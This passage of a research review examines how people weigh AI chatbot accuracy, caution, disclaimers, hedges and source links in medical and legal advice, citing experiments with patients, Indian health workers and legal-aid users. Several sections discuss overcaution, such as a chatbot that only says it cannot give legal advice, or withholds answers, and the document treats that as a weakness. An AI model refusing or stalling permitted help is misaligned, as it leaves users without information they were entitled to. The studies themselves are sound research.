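Bracic and colleagues conclude that AI performance mattered most, ahead of a clinician's presence and every form of approval. This is true over the full range they tested, but that range starts with a system worse than a general practitioner, which a clinic has little reason to offer. When the system was already reasonably good, participants valued oversight more than further gains in performance. Improving a system from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's adds 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence does. Improving it only to a specialist's level adds 5.7 points, about half as much as FDA approval.

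When people explained their first choice, 26% mentioned the AI's performance and 23% mentioned the clinician. Their trust ratings mostly followed the same pattern as their choices. However, performance at a general practitioner's level and a clinician's presence had almost the same effect on choice, while the former raised trust more.

Having a clinician in the room resembles a referral, except that the patient gives up nothing to get it. Every visit included a diagnosis, and the researchers told participants that all visits cost the same. The experiment therefore shows that people want a professional as well as an AI answer, but not whether they would accept a professional instead of an answer, perhaps after a week's wait.

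Some visits used an AI trained on data from people who were disproportionately white, male and wealthy. Disclosing this limitation did not make participants less likely to choose those visits than visits with no information about the data. Participants may have assumed the data was similarly skewed when they were told nothing, or they may not have seen such data as a problem.

The scenario covered a single complaint of moderate risk and gave people facts that few patients at a real clinic would know, such as how the AI compares with a specialist. Zhu (2026) also found that patients value information about an AI device's performance, its regulatory status and a provider's oversight, while information about data privacy influenced them less.

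### How typical these experiments are

Accuracy and related measures usually matter most to people. In a review of 27 choice studies, Zhang and colleagues found that effectiveness ranked first in 17 of 30 uses of medical AI. Features related to performance ranked first in six of the seven diagnostic uses. The way a tool presents its information ranked last more often than any other feature.

The pattern was weaker for tools that help someone make a decision, which are the closest to chatbots. Ease-of-use features ranked first in four of the seven cases involving these tools, although three of the four studies surveyed doctors, who have to fit a tool into a working day. In a study of AI health assistants among 300 South African university students, explainability ranked first.

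Only two of the 27 studies tested chatbots specifically. One is the Hebei experiment, and the other is a South Korean study of mental health chatbots, in which price was the most important feature. Participants in the Korean study would pay more for facial expressions and empathetic replies, about $2.31 a month, than for any other feature. The review lists effectiveness as the most important feature in the Hebei experiment, but price ranks first in the corrected figures. The review's count depends on the accuracy of such rankings, so 17 of 30 is best read as "often" and not as a precise share.

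Every choice in the review was hypothetical, and none of the studies compared what people chose with what they later did. The three experiments described in detail above show that people value accuracy when it is stated as a number or a comparison, but none of them offered a chatbot that hedged, refused or sent people elsewhere. A user of a real assistant sees only the caution and has to guess how much it improves accuracy.

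### Waiting for an answer that fits

An assistant that asks questions first takes longer, but people say they would give up some time for accuracy. In an Australian experiment on breast screening, covered in the same review, women would wait about 0.7 minutes for each additional percentage point of accuracy.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025) tested a chatbot that asks such questions. They start from the problem that people often do not know which details matter. Doctors learn to draw these out by taking a history, whereas a chatbot usually answers whatever the person typed. The researchers cite an experiment in which language models identified medical conditions accurately when given a full written scenario. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios with the same models, accuracy fell by more than half, to the level of people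 using no model.

The team built its Wayfinding AI by adapting Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. They used instructions and reinforcement learning (training that rewards desired behaviour) to make the model seek missing context. The unmodified model was the baseline.

The researchers interviewed 33 people over three rounds, then ran a larger comparison with 130. All of them brought their own health questions, such as unexplained weight gain, tinnitus or a child's fussiness, whereas participants in the choice experiments imagined their problems.

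The first round tested delay most directly. Ten people tried one version that answered immediately and another instructed to ask four to ten questions first. They valued the questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small and each participant had set aside an hour to talk to a researcher. People using a chatbot in everyday life may have less patience.

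By the final comparison, the Wayfinding AI no longer withheld its answer while it asked questions. It showed its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, and the answer could improve as the person replied. The 130 participants used both chatbots for at least three minutes each, in random order and without knowing which was which. They preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, the tailoring of its answers and its efficiency in answering their questions.

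The preference for its efficiency is the most surprising of these, because questions seem to slow a conversation down. Asking first may save time overall if a few questions spare the person a long general answer and several corrections. But the running answer meant that nobody had to wait, so this comparison cannot show that people accept a delay. The baseline also had no second column, so some of the preference may be for the layout rather than the questions.

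People's patience with questions depends on how the assistant asks them. Sayres and colleagues cite research showing that laypeople find two-part questions harder to answer concisely, even when an expert writes the questions. Another study they cite found that users of symptom checkers wanted both quick information and empathetic conversation, and these desires conflict. Putting the questions in a separate column from the answer partly addresses this problem, because people who tire of the questions can stop and still have an answer to read.

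Participants rated how well an answer seemed to fit their situation, but these ratings don't show whether the questions made the answers more accurate, since a confident wrong answer might also seem to fit. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because Sayres and colleagues also cite evidence that language models perform much worse when they receive information over several turns than all at once. Questions supply missing facts but also spread them across the conversation, and only a test against correct diagnoses could show which effect is larger. The researchers also told participants not to act on the chatbots' answers, so nobody faced the consequences of an error.

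### The chatbot that health workers liked least

In rural India, nearly a million women work as Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs. They come from the communities they serve, usually have a high-school education, and advise families on pregnancy, newborn care and vaccination. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested how 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan responded to chatbots that gave the same information in different voices.

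The researchers showed each worker pictures of WhatsApp conversations with four invented chatbots. When asked about the tuberculosis vaccine BCG, all four said to give it at birth, or within the first year if missed. The first chatbot was neutral and gave only this advice. The second said that 84% of ASHAs in the area did this, the third attributed the advice to Radhika, a fellow ASHA, and the fourth cited Health Department guidelines.

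Each worker first compared two pairs of chatbots and said which she preferred in each. She then read four exchanges and said whether she would follow the advice. Two were about routine matters with a clear official answer, and two about harder situations, such as a family that resists a hospital birth. About half of the advice was wrong, which the researchers revealed only at the end of the session.

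Wadhwa and colleagues summarise the results with a measure called calibrated trust:

calibrated trust = share of correct advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

Calibrated trust is the percentage of correct advice a worker follows minus the percentage of wrong advice she follows. A worker who follows all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice scores 100 points, and one who follows all the advice or none of it scores zero. A negative score means she follows wrong advice more often than correct advice. Across all four chatbots, the workers followed 84.7% of the correct advice on routine questions and 58.7% of the wrong advice, so their calibrated trust was 84.7 − 58.7 = 26.0 points. For the health department's chatbot, it was 90.5 − 9.1 = 81.4 points.

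| Voice of the chatbot | Times preferred, out of 61 | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's story | 53 | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0 |
| What most colleagues do | 36 | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5 |
| Neutral | 22 | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3 |
| Health department | 11 | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4 |

The last three columns cover the routine questions. On the harder questions, workers followed all of the wrong advice from the colleague's chatbot and 7.1% of the wrong advice from the health department's. The chatbot that reported what most colleagues do did worse than on routine questions, with workers following 80.0% of its wrong advice and only 71.4% of its correct advice.

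These percentages are based on small numbers. The 9.1% means that the workers followed one of 11 wrong answers, and following a second would have lowered calibrated trust from 81.4 to 72.3 points. Across routine and hard questions, they followed two of 25 wrong answers from the health department's chatbot and 34 of 36 from the colleague's. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, although the exact scores could easily change in a larger study. The paper reports identical regression results for the routine and the harder questions, which is probably an error, so it is safer to rely on the raw shares.

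The interviews suggest why the two voices had such different effects. Many ASHAs already turn to each other before a supervisor, and the friendly chatbot felt like an extension of that habit. One worker said she could ask it about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. Another had never heard the vaccine advice it gave her, but accepted it because a colleague had supposedly said the same. The official voice felt strict and reminded workers of their training. One who already knew the right answer said she found the mistake because she slowed down to compare the two.

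Another explanation is that the wrong answers made different kinds of claims. In the hospital birth example, the official chatbot falsely said that department guidelines tell ASHAs not to insist if the family refuses. A trained worker can check that against the guidelines she knows. The friendly chatbot said that an ASHA had stopped counselling such a family, which nobody could check and may well have happened somewhere. The official voice may have helped partly because it turned bad advice into a claim that these workers could recognise as false.

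If so, the result may not carry over to patients. The workers had an average of 15 years of experience, while most patients don't know any guidelines to check an answer against. An official voice might even make patients less likely to question a wrong answer. It would also be dishonest for an assistant to attribute advice to a health department that never gave it.

The measure doesn't account for how often the advice is wrong, which matters for reliable assistants. Suppose 90 out of 100 pieces of routine advice are correct. At the rates in the table, workers would follow about 81 of the correct pieces and one of the wrong ones if the advice came from the health department's chatbot. If it came from the colleague's chatbot, they would follow fewer correct pieces (about 68) and more wrong ones (about nine).

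Workers using the official voice handled about 91% of both correct and wrong advice properly. Someone who follows everything from an assistant that is right 95% of the time handles 95% of the advice properly, yet has a calibrated trust of zero. Once an assistant is right more than about 91% of the time, sceptical workers make more mistakes overall than people who follow everything. Scepticism is still worthwhile if following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring correct advice, which may often be the case in pregnancy and newborn care.

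Liking a chatbot also affects whether people use it, but the experiment did not measure use. Being better at spotting the official voice's errors does not help a worker who finds that voice too forbidding to ask about menstruation. She may ask a colleague, who could also be wrong, or ask no one.

### Which of these was a knowing trade

Only the choice experiments told people clearly what they would gain and lose. The Hebei experiment comes closest to showing whether people would knowingly trade completeness for trustworthiness, because it had women weigh practical advice against accuracy. The average woman would give up one level of practicality to raise a chatbot's accuracy from 60% to 100%, but not from 70% to 90%. However, no advice or money depended on her choice.

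The ten people in Google's first round of interviews answered several questions before they got a reply, trading time for an answer that fitted them better. They could feel the delay, but they could not tell whether it had made the answer more accurate. The answer was not meant to be any less complete.

The ASHAs preferred the chatbot that offered comfort and led them to accept more errors, but they did not knowingly trade accuracy for comfort, because they had no way of knowing about the errors when they chose. Nor did they choose a less complete answer, since all four chatbots gave equally full advice. Wadhwa and colleagues could have tested whether the ASHAs would knowingly make the trade by showing each worker how many wrong answers she had accepted from each chatbot and then asking again which one she preferred.

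## Whether warnings tell users what they are trading

People can knowingly give up completeness for reliability only if they can tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one. They mostly cannot do this with medical answers, and general warnings make them trust AI less without showing them which answers to doubt. Links to good sources helped in one experiment, although most participants never opened them. The studies in this section measured ratings, stated trust, or whether people's answers matched the AI's, but none offered a choice between a cautious answer and a complete one.

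### Good and bad medical answers look alike

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. The team, led from the MIT Media Lab, had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer them. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. From these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

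In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions and one answer to each, without knowing who had written the answers. They imagined being the patient and rated the answers, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness | Completeness and satisfaction | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
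| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

Participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and high-accuracy ones significantly higher, on the first three measures. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly among the three types of answer. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance.

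The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks. The physicians who graded the AI answers knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians graded the AI answers and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and at least one of those answers was full of typing errors. Participants may have preferred the AI answers because they were written more clearly, even though their medical quality was similar.

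To judge whether people make this trade knowingly, the more important comparison is between the high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers. Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers only 0.20 points less and were only 0.15 points less willing to follow them. Three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough for an answer to be labelled low-accuracy, so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than plainly wrong. Even so, a patient would want to know that most of the physicians who read an answer had doubts about it. People do notice some errors, as Nahar and colleagues' participants did with false answers to everyday questions, but the small differences in trust and willingness here are little help in deciding which advice to follow.

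### The warnings people see

A warning might help people who cannot judge an answer themselves, but such warnings have become rare in medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Over the whole period, only 2.5% of answers to questions about drug safety and interactions, such as whether to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, included one.

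Referrals are much more common. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Only 11% contained a disclaimer of this kind, but 85% recommended consulting a professional. When the question came from a patient or caregiver, 95% of answers made that recommendation.

Advice that appears in nearly every answer cannot help a patient tell good answers from bad ones. It can still be worth giving, because the patient may need an examination or a prescription however accurate the answer is. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, which would have the same limitation. But they also want the wording to depend on how serious the question is and how much harm an error could do, which would at least help people see when a mistake matters more.

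In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested whether the position of a disclaimer matters. Participants read short texts about finance, medicine and AI, with no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. The 378 trust ratings averaged 3.94 out of 5. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and these ratings ranged from an average of 3.12 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with a bold one. Placement had no statistically significant effect.

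These ratings came from only 52 people. Even if every rating were independent, the difference of 0.28 points between bold type and no disclaimer would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so the result is compatible with no effect or a fairly large one. The measure is also doubtful, since people who saw no disclaimer still reported that the disclaimer had influenced them moderately. The high average does not show that disclaimers failed to lower trust, because the paper does not compare trust in texts with and without one.

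According to the paper's subtitle, AI disclaimers "create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions". The participants made no such decisions, and the study did not test whether they were more confident than the texts deserved. The claim rests on a few written comments. In one, a respondent trusted the information more because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Some people may well react this way, but the study cannot show how many.

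### Lower trust is not better judgement

A much larger experiment found that fuller warnings do lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. The comparison group saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes" below a chat window. The other four first read a series of cards, each describing a risk, showing an AI reply to a health question and explaining what was wrong with it. Two of these groups read about risks specific to health and two about general risks. One group in each pair also read how language models work and why this leads to errors.

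Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations and answered questions about AI in general. People who had read the cards rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 in the comparison group. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks did. Explaining how models work had no statistically significant effect.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that was not significant. Many participants commented that they would be careful and check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

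Zhou and colleagues describe the warnings as a corrective for excessive trust. The results give this some support, because the people in the comparison group who knew least about AI trusted it most, and the cards brought such people's trust closer to that of better-informed people. But the experiment did not test whether people relied on correct answers or rejected wrong ones. The cards showed selected failures without indicating how often they happen, so readers could not tell how much trust was appropriate. Every group saw a warning, so the experiment also cannot show whether the standard line has any effect.

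Warnings can lower trust without improving judgement. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the same warning appears under every one. A reader made wary by the warnings who ignores half the answers at random avoids five errors but loses 45 correct answers. Now suppose the warning appears only on six of the wrong answers and nine of the correct ones. An answer with a warning then has a 40% chance of being wrong, and one without has about a 5% chance. A reader who ignores only the answers with warnings avoids six errors and loses nine correct answers. This reader trusts more of the assistant's answers than the first reader did, 85 instead of 50, but accepts four wrong ones instead of five.

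Real warnings often discourage people from following good advice as well as bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could change their answers, with a bonus for being right. Some saw a disclaimer urging them to check the advice, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance that left out the answer. These measures generally made people follow less bad advice, but also less good advice.

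Only the disclaimer improved people's judgement of when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. This is probably because people can check a logical argument by rereading it, but can't check an estimate of how many beans are in a photograph. Most patients reading about a drug interaction are more like the people given a bean estimate, unless they know where to look the interaction up.

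Confidence is not a good test of judgement either. In some parts of the experiment, Bo and colleagues found that people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice. If Zhou's warnings had made people more confident about when to rely on AI, that alone would not have shown that people had become better at deciding when to do so.

### How AI advice hides what people don't know

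People would need fewer warnings if they noticed when a question was beyond their knowledge. Marcoccia and colleagues found that AI advice made people far less willing to say "I don't know", which suggests that a ready answer makes them less likely to notice. Their experiments used questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and the model almost always answered them incorrectly.

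In one experiment, 843 people each answered six questions. Some of them gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| No money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Money at stake | 41% | 8% |

Money raised the share of questions people declined by nine percentage points without the AI and six with it. The AI lowered that share by about 30 points with or without money, and the difference between the two was not significant. In another experiment, where the researchers mentioned the payments only once, money had no significant effect on how often people declined. In a further experiment, people declined about as rarely when the advice appeared automatically as when they had to ask for it.

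When money was at stake, people who had the AI answered 16% of the questions correctly and 76% wrongly, and lost an average of about six cents per question. People without it answered 27% correctly and 32% wrongly, and lost about half a cent. Someone who knows that assistants are usually right is not foolish to follow one, but nothing in the AI's answers indicated that this was an exception. When no money was at stake, having the AI's answer raised participants' confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

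Seeing an assistant fail does not necessarily make people rely on it less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants found a model just as persuasive after four wrong answers in a row as after four correct ones. An unhelpful model persuaded people who were unsure of their own answer 61% of the time. Participants' reliance fell to about chance only when they were already very confident in their own answer and received feedback that the model kept getting things wrong. Someone asking about an unfamiliar symptom usually has neither that confidence nor that feedback.

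### Signals attached to a particular answer

Warnings could be more useful if they varied with the answer. Three experiments tested such signals with yes-or-no questions that the AI answered correctly half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Calibrated trust is again the difference between these two rates. The questions differed between experiments, so the figures can be compared only within each experiment.

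| Experiment | Signal | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | None | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| | "I'm not sure, but" | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Confidence scores | None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| | One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| | A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| | Uncertain words highlighted | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |
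| Sources | None | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| | Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The hedging figures come from *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the experiment on AI search answers described at the start. Its 404 participants answered medical questions and could use any source they liked. Those who saw first-person hedges on half the AI's answers got 72.8% of the questions right. Those who saw the AI's answers without hedges got 63.9% right, and those who never saw the AI's answers got 74.2%.

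The hedges appeared at random and seem to have helped by prompting people to look elsewhere. Participants reported using their own internet searches for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. This prompting is useful when the AI is wrong half the time, but less so when it is usually right. By the figures in the table, a random hedge lowers accuracy by 3.0 points on correct answers and raises it by 8.4 points on wrong ones, so it helps overall only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so the threshold is rough.

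Confidence scores are meant to show people which answers or claims are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three displays of these scores on medical questions with 192 people, and none improved accuracy. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree more with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Scores for each step of the reasoning made people check less, and the estimated chance of their opening a link fell from 56% to 32%. Inaccurate scores may be part of the reason, since models often assign high confidence to wrong answers and the researchers did not test how accurate these scores were. Better-calibrated scores might have helped people more.

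Links to sources were the only signal in the table that made people follow more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links with 308 participants, using trivia they were unlikely to know. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages even when the AI's answer was wrong, so a reader who opened one could find the contradiction. But 189 participants never opened any. Links also raised people's confidence in wrong answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Links may do harm if the pages don't support the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when their support was weak.

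Explanations did less to help people tell correct answers from wrong ones, because they made both more convincing. The exception was an explanation that contradicted itself. People followed 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

To make this trade knowingly, people also have to notice what a cautious answer leaves out, and omissions are especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants looked for flaws in an AI's written reasoning. When the reasoning omitted something, participants missed the flaw and still reported high trust or reliance in 35% to 42% of responses. For contradictions and hallucinations, the figure was 9% to 14%. People who receive a shortened answer about lisinopril may therefore think it is complete.

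On this evidence, sound sources help people most in judging whether an answer is right, but only if people read and understand them. Feedback on past errors can also help, though patients seldom get it in time. Neither sources nor feedback shows people what a cautious answer has left out, so the assistant has to tell them. For example, it can say that it has left out the safe dose because it is unsure of the figure, and that a pharmacist can provide it.

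## Legal and financial advice

To answer a legal question carefully, an AI often has to ask the user a question first, because the law varies by place and the answer depends on facts that people tend to leave out. Users of one legal-aid chatbot mostly asked for general information, but about a third wanted advice on what to do, which many lawyers think an AI should not give. When people did not know who had written legal advice, they were slightly more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on a lawyer's. In finance, people worried more about advice when the stakes were high. These studies measured what people asked for, how they rated advice and what they said while using a chatbot, but none had people choose between a cautious answer and a complete one.

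### Information about the law and advice on a case

A tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating might ask what repairs landlords have to make. This is a request for legal information, and the answer is the same for every tenant under the same law. If the tenant asks whether to stop paying rent, they want legal advice, which requires applying the law to their own lease, letters and payments. American states reserve that work for licensed lawyers.

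Lawyers often analyse a case by identifying the legal issue, stating the rule that governs it, applying the rule to the facts, and drawing a conclusion. In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) treat the first two steps as information and the last two as opinion or advice. For example, it is information to say that drink-driving is illegal in Washington State, but advice to tell someone who fell asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking that they may have committed this offence.

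Legal information and legal advice are hard to separate in practice. Cheong and colleagues cite a 1966 American case in which a court found that a booklet about trusts and tax amounted to unauthorised legal opinion. Even stating the right rule takes some judgement, because someone first has to decide which rule applies to the facts.

### Why users rarely supply enough to go on

The most basic fact that users leave out is the jurisdiction, the place whose law applies. When they do, a chatbot has to guess it before it can say anything useful about taxes or complaint procedures. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) shows that the guess depends on the language of the question and can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. Someone who writes in Spanish may live in Spain, Mexico or Texas. If they don't realise that the law differs between these places, they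 have no reason to check which place the answer applies to.

People also leave out details of the dispute itself. *LexPilot* (2026) reports a small experiment with 16 undergraduates, half of them law students. They read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important to the dispute, and the others included 68.1%, although their messages were almost as long.

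If the answer depends on three such details and people include each one independently, then at these rates a law student's message would contain all three 65% of the time and a layperson's 32% of the time. The rates are rough because each group had only eight people, and people may remember their own dispute better than one they have just read about.

A good memory would solve only part of the problem. According to *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal AI models, users sometimes hide facts that count against them or misunderstand what kind of case they have. Someone who lost money in an illegal fundraising scheme may call it fraud when the law treats it as a different offence.

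*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) compares three answers to a tenant with broken heating who has not said where they live. The first gives a single deadline as if it applied everywhere. The second says only "I cannot give legal advice about housing law." The third explains that deadlines depend on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the court or other body that would hear the case. It offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks for the tenant's location and the date they gave notice before stating a deadline. The third answer meets all five of the paper's criteria, while the refusal fails one even though everything in it is true.

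The tenant loses little from the third answer's caution, because they can get a deadline that applies to them by typing one more message. An assistant that withholds a drug dose because it is unsure may be withholding a correct figure, but no single deadline is correct for every tenant, so the first answer only looks more complete.

### What people ask a legal-aid chatbot

In *LLMs & Legal Aid*, Kuk and Harasta (2025) analysed 3,847 questions that 1,252 people asked an experimental chatbot between May and July 2023. Frank Bold, a Czech group that offers commercial and non-profit legal services, ran the chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-4 and Frank Bold's own legal articles.

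In about 65% of the questions, users wanted information, such as the meaning of a legal term or which authority handles a matter. In the other 35%, they wanted advice on what to do, and often asked which procedure to choose, what it would cost or how likely they were to win. Only 30% of all questions included any facts about the user's situation.

Many people asked for advice without describing a case. People sought advice in 1,349 questions, but only 1,153 questions of any kind included facts about a case, so at least 196 requests for advice included none. The true number is probably higher, because some people who described their situation will have wanted only information. The chatbot gave one answer to each question and did not allow follow-ups, so it could not ask for the missing facts.

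These shares are approximate. Another model, GPT-4o, sorted the questions, and Kuk and Harasta did not check its work. They warn that a different method could give significantly different figures. The chatbot may also have influenced what people asked, because it told them in advance which subjects it handled best. A few users typed only "divorce" and probably wanted help with their own case, so the share of people seeking such help may well be above 35%.

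### What lawyers recommend

In August 2023, Cheong and colleagues held workshops with 20 mostly US-based legal experts, including practising lawyers, academics and students. The researchers showed them realistic questions from the public, many from a Reddit forum for legal advice, and seven ways an AI could respond. The responses ranged from a content warning and a refusal to a recommendation to take specific action.

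The experts mostly preferred the middle of this range. Nobody chose the content warning, and few chose recommending actions. Most thought an AI could provide relevant legal information. To keep it from giving an opinion, they suggested it should not judge the user's case, predict the outcome, weigh pros and cons or recommend steps. A third of the questions to the Czech chatbot asked for much the same things.

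Some of the experts' reasons for caution concerned mistakes, such as invented court cases or laws that had since changed. Others would apply even to an AI that was always right. A court can order an AI company to hand over a user's conversations, which lack the protection that conversations with a lawyer have. A lawyer is liable for negligent advice, whereas AI companies use disclaimers to pass the risk to the user. The experts who used AI more often were more open to detailed, tailored answers, so the profession's views may have shifted as more lawyers have started using it.

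The experts' most discussed idea was for the AI to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does in a first meeting. This would help people work out what they needed to know and which facts mattered. One expert objected that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them takes deep judgement, and that this would start to "make the AI become your lawyer".

The workshops took place when OpenAI's models tended to refuse detailed legal advice. ChatGPT now drafts contracts on request, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that a later change to OpenAI's policy did not stop it. Researchers now study how well models question users rather than whether they should. *PLawBench* deliberately leaves key facts out of its questions and grades models on whether they find them. *DLawBench* (2026) tells the model to act as an experienced attorney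 who interviews a client, looks for inconsistencies in the client's account and applies the law of a stated jurisdiction. After a limited number of turns, the model must write a memo, even if it still lacks some facts.

This goes well beyond the information most of the 2023 experts were comfortable with. But these tests reflect what their designers expect of a good consultation. They do not show what practising lawyers now recommend, or whether real clients would put up with the questions.

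### Advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 people in the UK. They wrote 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property, based on real questions from Reddit. ChatGPT-4o and three lawyers, one for each area of law, each wrote a paragraph of advice on every problem.

In the first experiment, 100 people read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers. Half saw each answer labelled with its source. All participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. The second experiment repeated the unlabelled version with 78 new people.

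| Experiment | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First, without labels | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, with labels | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, without labels | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the advice wasn't labelled with its source, people in both experiments were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on lawyers' advice, although the second gap was only about a quarter of a point. The difference was not significant when the source was labelled. Most of the change came from the lawyers' advice, which scored 0.56 points higher with a label. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer. However, the evidence that labels changed the gap is weak because the result only just reached statistical significance.

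In the third experiment, 110 people judged whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. They did only slightly better than chance. Given one random answer from a lawyer and one from ChatGPT, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to be a lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The lawyers wrote an average of 170 words, compared with ChatGPT's 124. ChatGPT used more complex language, scoring 72 to the lawyers' 57 on a readability scale where higher numbers mean harder text. Participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but the experiments did not test this.

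The ratings don't establish that people prefer a confident machine to a careful professional, because both sources answered the question and nobody compared a cautious and a full answer from the same source. The answers also differed in length, wording and legal substance, any of which could explain the ratings. ChatGPT was not clearly the less cautious source. It suggests getting outside help in all three pairs of answers that the paper prints in full, while the lawyers do so in one.

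The researchers also did not assess whether the advice was correct, and the two sources sometimes disagreed. In one problem, a council had rejected a homeowner's metal fence. ChatGPT's advice was to comply with the council. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits usually needs no planning permission, and that the rules restrict its material or colour only in special cases such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. Without knowing which answers were correct, no one can say whether participants favoured the more trustworthy source.

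### Acting on legal advice from AI

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for their own legal matters. Only 17.3% mentioned checking the advice independently, for example with a professional, an official source or another model. In 30 of the discussions, the user asked other Reddit members to assess the advice while there was still time to change course.

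Owens and colleagues conclude that most people acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. The posts only partly support this. Some people may have checked the advice without saying so, and a post that doesn't mention checking doesn't show why the person trusted the advice. In Stuff, a South African technology magazine, Schneiders and two colleagues suggest using AI for early questions, such as which area of law applies, and checking with a lawyer before acting. This is sensible for people who can afford a lawyer, but many use AI because they can't.

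People's stated attitudes to using AI for legal advice are mildly favourable. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that people already trust information from AI on legal matters, among other subjects. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) had 488 German adults read a story in which a tenant and a landlord both consult an AI about their dispute. On average, respondents rated their agreement that the benefits outweigh the risks at 3.29 out of 5. The benefit they mentioned most was practical help, such as drafting letters and setting out the options.

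Survey respondents' most common worry was that the AI would make errors, but the researchers counted overly vague answers and wrong answers in the same category. A developer can reduce wrong answers by making an assistant more cautious, but that may also make its answers vaguer. The survey therefore can't show whether people would rather put up with vague answers or wrong ones.

### Financial advice when the stakes are high

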